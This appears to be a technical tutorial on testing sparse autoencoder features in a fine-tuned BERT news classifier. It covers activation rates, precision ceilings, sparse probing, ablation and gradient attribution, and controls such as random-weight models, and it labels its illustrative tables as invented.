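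### Activation rates over tokens and over texts

A feature that is rare among tokens can be common among texts, because a text has many tokens and one active token is enough. If a feature is active on a share $q$ of tokens, independently of each other, its activation rate over texts of $L$ tokens is

$$r = 1 - (1-q)^L$$

For $q$ = 1% and $L$ = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The average feature in the AG News SAE, with a token rate of 0.13%, would be active on about 5.6% of 44-token items.

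Real activations are rarely independent. An article that mentions a medal once is likely to mention it again, and a feature for the topic of the text may be active on every token. The general rule is $r = qL/a$, where $a$ is the average number of active tokens in a text that activates the feature. With a token rate of 1% and 50-token texts, the possibilities are:

| Where the feature is active | Active tokens per active text | Activation rate over texts |
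|---|---|---|
| At most once per text | 1 | 50% |
| Independently on each token | 1.27 | 39% |
| On five tokens whenever it appears | 5 | 10% |
| On every token of a text | 50 | 1% |

All four features have the same token rate, but their text rates differ by a factor of fifty, so both are worth reporting. A text rate far below the independent value means the activations cluster in a few texts, as with a topic feature or a name that an article repeats. A text rate above it means the activations are spread unusually evenly. An extreme example is a feature for the separator token, which is active on about 2% of tokens and 100% of texts.

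Text length also affects comparisons between datasets. If activations were independent, a feature active on 1% of tokens would be active on 92% of film reviews of 250 tokens. It would look useless on those reviews but moderately selective on shorter news items.

### The ceiling on precision

A feature's activation rate over texts limits how specific to one class it can be. Suppose a class makes up a share $p$ of the texts and a feature is active on a share $r$. The texts that are both active and in the class make up a share recall × $p$ of the dataset. Dividing by $r$ gives

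$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times p}{r} \le \frac{p}{r}$$

Sports texts make up 25% of AG News, so a feature that is active on 40% of all texts can't have a precision for Sports above 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, even if it is active on every Sports text. With a recall of 0.8, its precision would be 0.5. The broad feature from the comparison of specificity scores was active on 1,500 of 4,000 texts, so its precision of 0.60 is close to the maximum of 0.67.

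Because of this ceiling, a low token rate can make a feature look more selective than it is. A feature that is active on only 1% of tokens may still be active on 39% of texts, which limits its precision for one of four equal classes to 0.63.

Raising the activation threshold lowers $r$ and so raises the maximum possible precision, but a feature with $r < p$ can't have perfect recall. For example, a feature that fires on 10% of all texts can be active on at most 0.10/0.25 = 40% of the Sports texts. Only a feature with $r = p$ can have both perfect precision and perfect recall.

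### Predicting a class from a few features

Sparse probing can test the remaining claim, that a few features are enough to predict a class. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed this method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. It trains a linear classifier on a limited number of neurons. They call this number $k$, but "probe size" is clearer because the $k$ of a TopK SAE is unrelated. A plot of the probe's score against its size shows how many neurons it takes to predict a property.

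Choosing the neurons is the difficult step, because there are about 75 million ways to pick three of 768. Gurnee and colleagues first filtered the neurons by mean difference, the gap between a neuron's average activations with and without the property. For small probes, they then used an algorithm that can find the provably best set among the remaining neurons. For larger ones, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. They scored the probes on held-out data with F1. F1 is better than accuracy for Sports, because a probe that never predicts Sports is 75% accurate on AG News.

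"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested over 100 properties on the inner feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are generative models that were not fine-tuned for classification. On average, detecting a property took fewer neurons in larger models, especially for programming languages and facts about people, but the number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. For "social security", three neurons in one layer each responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from other text.

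That example is evidence of superposition, but a probe can also score low with one neuron and high with several because its category is a union of narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for the names of athletes in particular sports, and a probe for "athlete" would need several of them. Only one of these neurons is active on each athlete, while superposition requires several to be active at once. "Sports" in AG News is also a union of narrower categories, so a Sports probe that needs ten features may be combining ten subtopics.

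A high score with a single neuron doesn't establish what the neuron represents, either. On a wider range of text, most of the athlete neurons responded to anything about their sport, and the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

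### Sparse probes on SAE features

If each SAE feature represents a single concept, SAE features should suit sparse probing better than neurons do, but the evidence is mixed. Gallifant and colleagues used existing SAEs for the 2 and 9 billion parameter Gemma 2 models, choosing those with an L0 closest to 100. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the result. They excluded fine-tuned models, so their results don't directly apply to a fine-tuned BERT.

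In detecting toxic text in several languages, classifiers using the full set of binarised features had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90. Those using the last token's hidden state scored 0.80 to 0.85, and those using 10 to 50 SAE features, chosen by mean difference, scored 0.75 to 0.80. This suggests that toxicity is spread over more features than these small selections contain. However, the paper also reports that the small selections had a higher average F1 than the full set in a comparison that included transfer between languages, so it isn't clear how much using fewer features lowers F1.

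The good result for the full set of features is not evidence that a few are enough, because the classifier could use at least 16,000. Binarising the sums also makes the result depend on text length. For example, a feature with an activation of 0.05 on every token counts as inactive in a 10-token text but active in a 44-token one.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers trained on the hidden states, including logistic regression. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks and mainly used Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, picked by mean difference. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Comparing the two results shows what a practitioner would gain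 from having SAEs available.

The procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve average performance when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong. They also often generalised worse to changed texts. A single feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the concept.

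SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while their width hardly mattered. Two kinds of sparsity conflicted, because allowing fewer active features per token made it harder to predict a property from a small set of features. Choosing a very small $k$ to get readable features may therefore make the classes harder to find.

The disagreement with Gallifant and colleagues probably comes largely from the baselines. Their SAE features covered the whole text, while the hidden-state probe saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced this effect on 60 tasks:

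| Comparison | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| SAE probe and baselines both use the last token | 2.2% |
| SAE probe uses each feature's maximum over all tokens, baselines use the last token | 19.6% |
| Both may use all tokens | 8.7% |

In the last row, the added baseline learns which tokens to weight most. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs therefore came from using the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binarising the features and got worse results, but they took maxima instead of sums and used 128 features instead of the full set, so it is unclear whether binarising helps in the original setting.

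Three of the 113 tasks come from AG News, and each asks whether a text belongs to one particular class. The same feature had AUCs of 0.990, 0.988 and 0.991 on them. Its automatic description mentions mathematical and programming notation, and Kantamneni and colleagues list it as spurious because it separates the texts by length. An AUC near 1 requires almost all texts of a class to have the feature's highest values or almost all to have its lowest, so one feature can single out at most two of the four classes. The third result would be impossible if the negative examples were ordinary items from the other three classes, so the positive and negative examples must differ in some way unrelated to their topic. On two of these tasks, every probing method in a later comparison had an AUC of 1.000, so those two tasks can't show which method is better.

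### Sparse probing on a fine-tuned BERT

None of these three studies probed a fine-tuned classifier, but the method carries over easily. One picks the features on one set of texts, trains the probes there, and measures F1 on another set. The result only means something next to the same probe sizes on neurons and on the base model. These invented F1 scores for Sports show how to read such a comparison:

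| Units | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, base model | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Neurons, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SAE features, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning made Sports much easier to predict from a few neurons, although most of the information was already in the base model. The SAE adds nothing on this measure, so we can't credit it with discovering that Sports has a sparse representation. Its features might still be easier to interpret.

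The number of units a probe needs depends on how those units are chosen. At the last layer, for instance, one unit is enough by construction if it is a direction built from the head's weight vectors. The number of features a class needs is therefore only meaningful if the set of features was fixed without using the class labels.

A small probe also doesn't show that the other features lack the information. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a sparse probe can leave out important neurons that are redundant in the dataset. To check for this, one can remove the chosen features and train a new probe on the rest. If F1 drops from 0.91 to 0.90, the remaining features together predict Sports almost as well. If it drops to 0.40, the information is concentrated in the few features the first probe used.

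## Testing whether the classifier uses the feature

A feature can be active almost only on Sports texts and still have no effect on the prediction. It may raise all four class scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, or it may repeat evidence that other features also provide. It may belong to a word token at the last layer, where it can't reach the classification head. Or the later layers may not respond to its direction, since BERT learned many distinctions in pre-training that aren't needed to sort news into four classes. Selectivity scores and sparse probes don't distinguish these features from ones that affect the prediction, because they only compare activations with labels. Testing for an effect requires changing the feature inside the model and measuring how the output changes.

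### Removing a feature from the hidden state

Suppose an SAE at layer 9 has a candidate sports feature $j$ that is active on word tokens. An ablation takes these steps:

1. Run the text through layer 9 and encode each token's hidden state $h$ into activations $z$.
2. Decode them into the reconstruction $\hat h$ and store the error $e = h - \hat h$.
3. Set $z_j$ to zero on every token and decode again.
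4. Add $e$ back to the result.
5. Run layers 10 to 12 and the head on the changed states, and compare the output with the original.
6. Do the same with control features.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to a single subtraction:

$$h' = (\hat h - z_j d_j) + e = h - z_j d_j$$

If $h$ = (2, 1), $z_j$ = 1.5 and $d_j$ = (0.6, 0.8), subtracting the feature's contribution $z_j d_j$ from $h$ gives (1.1, −0.2). The rest of $h$ stays the same, so any change in the output must come from removing that contribution. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses this subtraction to test SAE features in generative models.

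Without step 4, the comparison with the original output would mix the feature's effect with that of the reconstruction error. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail and colleagues leave the error out but compare two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without. This also isolates the feature's effect, but measures it on the reconstruction rather than on the original classifier. For BERT on AG News, the difference hardly matters, because the reconstruction alone changed less than 1.4% of predictions with every method. For Llama on the tweet sentiment data, the plain SAE's reconstruction changed 29.5% of predictions. On the texts where a feature was active, removing it from the reconstruction flipped nearly 29% of predictions on average, the plain SAE's highest rate for any model and dataset. The poor reconstruction may have moved many texts close to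 the boundary between classes, where predictions flip easily.

Zero is a sensible replacement value for most SAE features because it is their value on most inputs. It can be a bad choice for neurons. If a neuron is near −3 on most texts and near 0 on Sports texts, setting it to zero barely changes the Sports texts and makes all the others look more like Sports texts. Setting it to its mean (−2.25 if there are four equally common classes) removes the difference between the classes. This method, called mean ablation, also suits SAE features active on nearly every token.

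Controls are necessary because removing any large enough vector will change some predictions. A control feature $k$ should activate about as often as the tested feature $j$, and the removed vectors $z_j d_j$ and $z_k d_k$ should have similar lengths. Ideally, both features are active on the same texts.

Liu and Deng's experiment on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B shows why the length of the whole vector matters. They used the models' weights to predict which output token each feature promotes, then ablated 100 features per layer whose predicted tokens formed a coherent group. They paired each with a control feature that lacked such a group but was matched for the norm of its direction and active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, removing the selected feature changed the score of its predicted token more. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.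 However, they ran each test on the text that activated the selected feature most strongly, while the control only had to be active there. Larger activations may therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so wide.

### Measuring the change

Recovery accuracy, the share of predictions that stay the same when $\hat h$ replaces $h$, checks the SAE before any ablation. The label-flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted class changes when the feature is ablated. Total variation distance (TVD) measures how far the probabilities move on one text, from $p_c$ to $p'_c$:

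$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - p'_c|$$

The total variation distance (TVD) is 0 if the class probabilities don't change and 1 if all the probability moves to classes that had none. Lowering the Phelps item's Sports score by 0.5 moves 0.021 of the probability from Sports to the other three classes, so the TVD is 0.021.

Le Bail and colleagues also measured the change in accuracy, and all three measures ranked the extraction methods in the same order. The measures can disagree for a single feature, though. If an ablation corrects ten predictions and makes ten correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same despite 20 flips. TVD can also miss effects on texts that the classifier labels with high confidence. With two classes, cutting the winning score's lead over the other score from 10 to 8 gives a TVD of only 0.0003. Recording the change in the lead as well would show these effects.

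### All texts, or only those where the feature is active

Suppose a feature is active on 5% of the 7,600 AG News test texts, or 380, and removing it flips 20% of those, or 76. The conditional label-flip rate is 20%. The overall rate is 76/7,600 = 1%. With zero ablation, texts on which the feature is inactive can't change, so

$$\text{overall rate} = \text{activation rate} \times \text{conditional rate}$$

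Le Bail and colleagues take this distinction from causal inference, which separates a treatment's average effect on a whole population from its effect on the people who received it. The conditional rate shows whether a rare feature matters when it occurs, while the overall rate shows how much the classifier's output depends on it in practice. The two rates can differ greatly. A typical ClassifSAE concept for BERT on AG News had a conditional rate of about 14%, but it was active on under 10% of texts, so its overall rate would be about 1.4%.

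A conditional rate should appear with the number of texts it is based on, because a feature that is active on only two texts scores 50% if ablating it flips the prediction on one of them. The formula also fails for mean ablation, which gives the feature a small positive value on texts where it was inactive.

Both rates depend on how close the texts are to a class boundary. A feature for technology companies will often be active on texts near the boundary between Business and Sci/Tech, where even a small contribution may change the predicted label. A feature for match reports may contribute five times as much without changing any labels, because its texts are far from a boundary. Controls that are active on the same texts correct for this difference.

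### Which classes lose accuracy

If the classifier uses a feature as evidence for Sports, removing it should hurt performance on Sports more than on the other classes. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) offer a useful design for this test, although their models process images. They train a linear probe to predict the class from SAE activations and rank the features for each class by the probe's weights. They then set the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 features to zero and measure how much accuracy falls on that class. Because they rank by probe weight, their choice of features doesn't depend on the score they are testing, which measures whether each feature has a single meaning.

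For a text classifier, two changes are advisable. The probe should only select the features, and the accuracy should come from the classifier's own remaining layers, because a probe can depend on information that the classifier ignores. The test should also include the classes that the features are not supposed to affect. These invented accuracies show why:

| Ablated feature | Sports | World | Business | Sci/Tech |
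|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Match statistics | 90% | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| People's names | 90% | 86% | 84% | 89% |
| Matched control | 98% | 94% | 90% | 90% |

Removing either named feature lowers the Sports score by 8 points. Removing the match statistics feature leaves the other classes unchanged on average, while removing the names feature lowers them by 5.3 points. World gains a point in the second row because the classifier now correctly labels some World texts that it had called Sports. A fall in the Sports score tends to produce such gains, so average accuracy over all classes understates the effect of a class-specific feature.

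### The direct contribution to a class score

If the head applies its weights directly to the hidden state that the SAE describes, one can calculate the effect of a feature without running the model again. Writing $h$ as the sum of the SAE's parts and the error gives

$$s_c = b_c + w_c \cdot b + \sum_j z_j\,(w_c \cdot d_j) + w_c \cdot e$$

Feature $j$ contributes $z_j(w_c \cdot d_j)$ to the score for class $c$, and ablating it removes that amount. Suppose $z_j = 2$ on the Phelps item, and $w_c \cdot d_j$ is 0.4 for Sports and −0.1 for World. The feature adds 0.8 to the Sports score and subtracts 0.2 from the World score, so ablating it reduces the lead of Sports over World from 3.8 to 2.8. If $w_c \cdot d_j$ were 0.4 for all four classes, the feature would still add 0.8 to Sports, but ablating it would change no probability. The difference between two classes' contributions is therefore more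 informative than either contribution alone.

The products $w_c \cdot d_j$ depend only on the weights, so one matrix multiplication gives all 24,576 of them (6,144 features times four classes). Liu and Deng compute the same kind of product for the output tokens of generative models and use ablation to test whether the predicted effects occur.

The released BERT breaks the formula, because its pooling layer lies between the final [CLS] state and the head:

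$$u = \tanh(W_p h + b_p), \qquad s_c = w_c \cdot u + b_c$$

The tanh function is steep near zero and almost flat beyond about 2, so a feature's effect depends on the rest of the text. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to one coordinate of $W_p h + b_p$. If the coordinate totals 0.5, removing the feature lowers its tanh from 0.46 to 0. If it totals 2.5, removing the feature lowers its tanh from 0.987 to 0.964, a change about twenty times smaller.

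The effect of removing several features isn't the sum of their separate effects either. Suppose the coordinate is 2.5 and two features contribute 1.0 each. Removing either one lowers tanh by 0.08, but removing both lowers it by 0.52. The simplest solution is to train the SAE on $u$, where the formula is exact. At any earlier layer, a feature's effect also passes through attention, feed-forward networks and normalisation, so only an ablation gives it exactly.

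### Gradients as a cheaper approximation

The gradient $\partial s_c / \partial h$ gives the rate at which the class score changes as each coordinate of the hidden state changes. Multiplying it by the vector that an ablation would remove estimates the ablation's effect:

$$\Delta s_c \approx z_j \left(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h} \cdot d_j\right)$$

For a feature on word tokens, one sums the estimate over the tokens. If the head is linear and takes $h$ directly as input, the gradient is $w_c$ and the estimate equals the direct contribution.

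Using gradients is faster than ablating features one at a time. Each text has up to 352 active features, so ablating each one on all 7,600 test texts could take 2.7 million runs of the remaining layers. Computing the gradients for all features and all four classes takes 30,400 backward passes.

The estimate is poor where the output has flattened. In the example with two features supplying 1.0 each, the slope of tanh at 2.5 is 0.027, so the gradient predicts that removing both will lower the output by 0.05, but the output actually falls by 0.52. Averaging the gradient over many small steps between the feature's actual activation and zero fixes this, but each step requires a pass through the model. A reasonable compromise is to rank all features by the simple gradient, then ablate the top few hundred and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives an estimate of how many important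 features the gradient missed.

Subtracting a reference value can make the scores more specific to a class. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) does this for tokens in BERT text classifiers. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between a token's hidden state and one from a text with almost no evidence for the class, then weights the result by attention. For the review "It is very slow", this method ranked "slow" highest, while an earlier method that used activations without a reference failed to mark the word as important. References from the same class gave the worst results of the three kinds compared.

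Applying the idea to SAE features would mean replacing $z_j$ with the difference between $z_j$ and the feature's activation on a reference text. A feature equally active on Sports and Business texts would then score zero. Han and colleagues did not test this, so it would need checking against ablations.

### Interventions in fine-tuned text classifiers

Yu and colleagues tested whether their clusters affect RoBERTa's predictions. For each text, they found the cluster of its most influential token at the last layer and averaged the training vectors in that cluster. They subtracted this average from the text's final [CLS] state and ran the classification head on the result. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

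| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.31% | 55.91% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Inference | 87.69% | 82.08% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

The change of up to 46% may not show that the classifier uses these concepts, because removing information about the class itself could also produce it. On film reviews, 95% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters each belonged to a single class, and the most influential token in that layer is usually [CLS]. The subtracted vector is therefore often close to the average [CLS] state of many positive reviews or many negative ones.

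Suppose positive reviews in a cluster average 2 along the direction that separates the classes, and the boundary is at 0. After the subtraction, a review at 2.3 moves to 0.3 and stays positive, while one at 1.7 moves to −0.3 and flips to negative. Even if the cluster represented nothing more specific than "positive", about half of its reviews would flip, close to the observed 44% and 46%.

Subtracting random vectors shows only that the length of the vector isn't responsible for the effect. It doesn't rule out the direction that separates the classes, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to that one, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. A better test would subtract the difference between the cluster's average and the average of other texts in the same class. If that changed predictions, the specific concept would matter.

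The small effect on inference also fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts. But BERT's inference clusters mixed the classes, and if RoBERTa's did too, subtracting the cluster averages would leave most of the difference between the classes.

Durrani and colleagues intervened on the text instead of the hidden state. They took each word from a class-polarised cluster and put it in front of every sentence that the model had assigned to the opposite class. The success rate is the share of these word and sentence pairs that changed the prediction. They averaged it over the five most successful clusters for each class, with these results for layer 12:

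| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Non-toxic to toxic | Toxic to non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.4% | 44.7% | 59.3% | 8.9% |
| XLM-R | 43.0% | 33.7% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
| ALBERT | 77.2% | 70.9% | 91.5% | 0% |

They conclude that the models are fragile and depend heavily on single words. This is convincing for sentiment, because one added word shouldn't reverse the sentiment of a whole review sentence. It is less convincing for hate speech, because one of the toxic clusters they show consists of racial slurs, and putting a slur in front of a harmless sentence may make it hateful.

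These adversarial triggers are weaker evidence about the clusters because adding a word changes the hidden states of all tokens at every layer. Durrani and colleagues also don't report a control with neutral words. ALBERT's results for hate speech (91.5% in one direction and 0% in the other) would also occur if almost any added word pushed the model towards "toxic".

Combining a trigger with an ablation would test whether the trigger works through a particular feature. Suppose adding "medal" to a Business item changes its predicted class to Sports. If ablating a sports feature changes the class back to Business, and ablating a matched control doesn't, the trigger worked at least partly through that feature.

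### Selective units that were not the important ones

Most research on whether class-selective units matter comes from image networks. Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the increase in the network's loss with each unit's class selectivity. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Selectivity and importance were unrelated in the later layers, which are more like the layers where class features appear in BERT.

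Average accuracy over all classes can hide the effect of removing a class-specific unit. With ten equal classes, removing a unit that affects only one of them can't reduce overall accuracy by more than about 10 points, even if that class fails completely. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring each class separately. Removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but often severely reduced accuracy on a few classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted that damage reasonably well. The two results are compatible, which is a strong reason to report accuracy by class. However, *Selectivity considered harmful* notes in its review of such studies that the damaged class isn't always the one the unit prefers.

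Leavitt and Morcos (2020) object that single-unit ablation can show whether a trained network depends on a selective unit, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. To test the need for selectivity, they added a term to the training loss that made units more or less selective. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks didn't need class selectivity to perform well, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. Someone examining a finished classifier usually only needs to know whether it depends on the unit, which ablation can show. But the training results suggest that a classifier can work well with few class-specific neurons, so failing to find any is not a sign of a fault.

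The result can also depend on when in training the test is run. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating selective neurons reduced accuracy more in the first epochs than later. BERT fine-tuning usually lasts only a few epochs, but it starts from a trained model, so it isn't clear whether it resembles early or late training.

For language, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a 2019 study in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. SAE features may behave differently from the units in these studies, because each feature is a direction that can combine many neurons. The image results are a good reason to test selectivity and importance separately, but they don't predict how the tests will turn out on a fine-tuned BERT.

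### Redundancy and group ablation

Ablating one feature may have no effect because the same evidence is available elsewhere. Two narrow features may each support Sports, or a function such as tanh may be so flat at its current input that removing one feature barely changes its output. An earlier layer may also have copied the evidence to another token. If attention copied the information in "medal" to [CLS] at layer 7, removing the feature from "medal" at layer 9 leaves that copy in place. Ablating the feature at several layers, with an SAE for each, can reveal this.

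Removing features in groups deals with the other causes. For two features, A and B, the useful quantity is the interaction in their effects on the score:

$$\text{interaction} = \Delta_{AB} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_B)$$

In the tanh example, the joint loss was 0.52 and the two single losses added up to 0.16, so the interaction is 0.36. The interaction is positive when each feature can partly replace the other, and negative when their effect depends on both being present. For example, if the classifier responds to "gold" only when "medal" is also present, removing either feature might produce a loss of 1.0, and removing both might also produce a loss of 1.0. The interaction is then −1.0, because adding the single losses counts the same effect twice.

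There are an enormous number of possible groups, so one needs a rule for choosing them. Features can be grouped because they prefer the same class, are often active together, or have similar directions. Grouping by class exposed the redundancy in the plain SAE of Le Bail and colleagues. One then removes the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on features, as Filus and Pokuciński do, and plots the loss of accuracy on each class. If accuracy drops sharply at first, a few features provide most of the evidence, whereas if it stays flat and drops late, the features are redundant.

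Each control group should contain as many features as the group being tested, and the combined vector it removes should be the same length. Matching the lengths of individual features isn't enough, because vectors that point in similar directions have a longer sum than vectors that don't. For example, the sum of two vectors of length 1 has length 2 if they point in the same direction and about 1.4 if they are at right angles.

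One can also keep the group and remove every other feature. Le Bail and colleagues do this to measure recovery accuracy, setting all SAE features to zero except the 20 selected concepts. This test shows whether the group is sufficient for the prediction, while ablation shows whether it is necessary. If twelve sports features alone preserve 97% of Sports predictions, but removing them changes only 3%, the classifier can use those twelve but doesn't depend on them. The rest of the hidden state, including the SAE's error, must then contain enough evidence for Sports.

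## Ruling out false findings

The tests in the previous sections can all run on one dataset, one SAE and one model, and any of the three can make a feature look better than it is. A sports feature may pass a crossed test, a permutation test and an ablation on AG News and still respond to something else in other texts. It may also be just as clear in the base model, or disappear in a retrained SAE. Each of these errors has a control, and most of the controls reuse code from the original analysis.

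### Patterns that come from the dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected final [CLS] states for 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They then read the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given neuron.

For neuron 221 in layer 12, the Quora sentences that activate it most are questions about what a song means. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset begin with a date and describe an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, people take things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one source would have given the neuron a clear name that didn't fit the others.

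To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated 25 sets of top-activating sentences for neurons, 33 for random directions, and 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

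The result for random directions is the most worrying, because nothing in BERT's training singles them out. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar hidden states, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours that have something in common. Each source occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours is at the far end for each source. Unusual sentences contribute to the illusion (one Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons), but it persisted when they removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

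Some directions do keep a meaning across sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each source's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. The rate expected by chance is 1.7%, since only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups rise or fall throughout. It happened in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, compared with fewer than one in ten million expected by chance. The words with the most such neurons were mainly general ones like "can" and "is".

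These results concern BERT-base without fine-tuning. A news classifier is partly safe from the problem because it only has to handle news. If a feature responds to match reports in news and to census figures in Wikipedia, the classifier can still use it to detect match reports. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this a dataset-level concept, a direction that is meaningful only in the region where the dataset's texts lie. The label only needs to include the domain, as in "match reports, among news items".

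Fine-tuning may make random directions more likely to look class-specific, because it pulls the activations of each class together and pushes the classes apart. Suppose two class means are twice as far from each other as a typical text is from its own class mean. Projecting onto a random direction shrinks both distances by about the same factor, so the two means will typically still differ by about two standard deviations. Even if the highest class leads the next by only one standard deviation, and the activations are roughly normal, on average more than nine of the top ten AG News test texts will come from the highest class. A random direction will often look class-specific to someone who reads only its top texts.

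The main control is to test the feature's label on texts from a second source. News from another outlet or a later year shows whether the label holds for the kind of text the classifier will be used on. A different genre, such as encyclopaedia articles, shows whether the label describes the feature more generally. The label should be written from AG News alone, and someone should then use it to predict which of the new texts activate the feature. Whoever writes the labels should also see the top texts for random directions, mixed in unmarked, to show how often that person finds a pattern where there is no learned unit.

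### Patterns that the method finds anywhere

An SAE with thousands of features is too large for anyone to go through by hand, so researchers often have a language model describe the features. For each feature, the model receives texts that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A language model then uses this description to predict the feature's behaviour on other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

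The prediction can take three forms. In simulation, which takes the most compute, the model estimates the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the real values. In detection, the model picks out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it receives texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the active ones.

A detection score depends strongly on which inactive texts are used. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of AG News items, all of them Olympic reports, and its description is just "sport". The judge will correctly label every active text, but it will also label the remaining Sports items as active. These are 15% of the dataset, or one in six of the inactive texts, so the judge's accuracy averaged over active and inactive texts is (100% + 83%)/2 = 92%. If all the inactive texts are Sports items, the same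 description scores 50%, which is no better than guessing. The inactive texts should therefore include some from the feature's own class.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score shows that the model has learned anything. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia generative models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models, after replacing each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

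For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions of the smaller models had relatively low scores, so the test can still be useful for some models. A further control gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector at the input, and scores were then close to chance.

This control suggests that an SAE can find a feature for "medal" in a random network because the word still has the same input vector each time, and the layers above preserve some of that regularity. A language model can then easily describe the feature. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve, or even strengthen, sparse structure already in the input, but they leave open which effect matters more.

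They did find a measure that distinguishes the models. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 bits for a feature active only on "medal" and 3 bits for one whose activation is spread evenly over eight words. In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth. In the random models it tended to be lower, so their features mostly followed one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't a sign of quality by itself, because the control with new random vectors also had high entropy. A feature with high entropy and a good description in the upper layers is harder to explain without training. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones, only that the average scores fail to show the difference.

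The random-weights control for a BERT classifier involves replacing the weights of the twelve layers with random ones, training the same kind of SAE and repeating the search. One version should keep the token embeddings, because they already carry information about topics. The random model may well contain a "medal" feature with a precision of 0.9 for Sports. In that case, a precision of 0.9 in the trained classifier is no evidence that training produced the feature.

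Training on shuffled labels tests only whether learning the classes mattered. This control fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on the same AG News texts for the same number of steps, but with the labels reassigned at random. Unlike permuting labels for a selectivity score, this produces a different model. Because its training labels are unrelated to topic, any clean sports feature in it must come from pre-training or from the texts themselves.

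A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, shows how well vocabulary explains a feature's behaviour. The simplest version predicts the feature's activation on each text from the counts. If it predicts well on new texts, the feature may be responding to little more than particular words, but it could also be responding to the topic, since the words in most AG News items indicate their topic.

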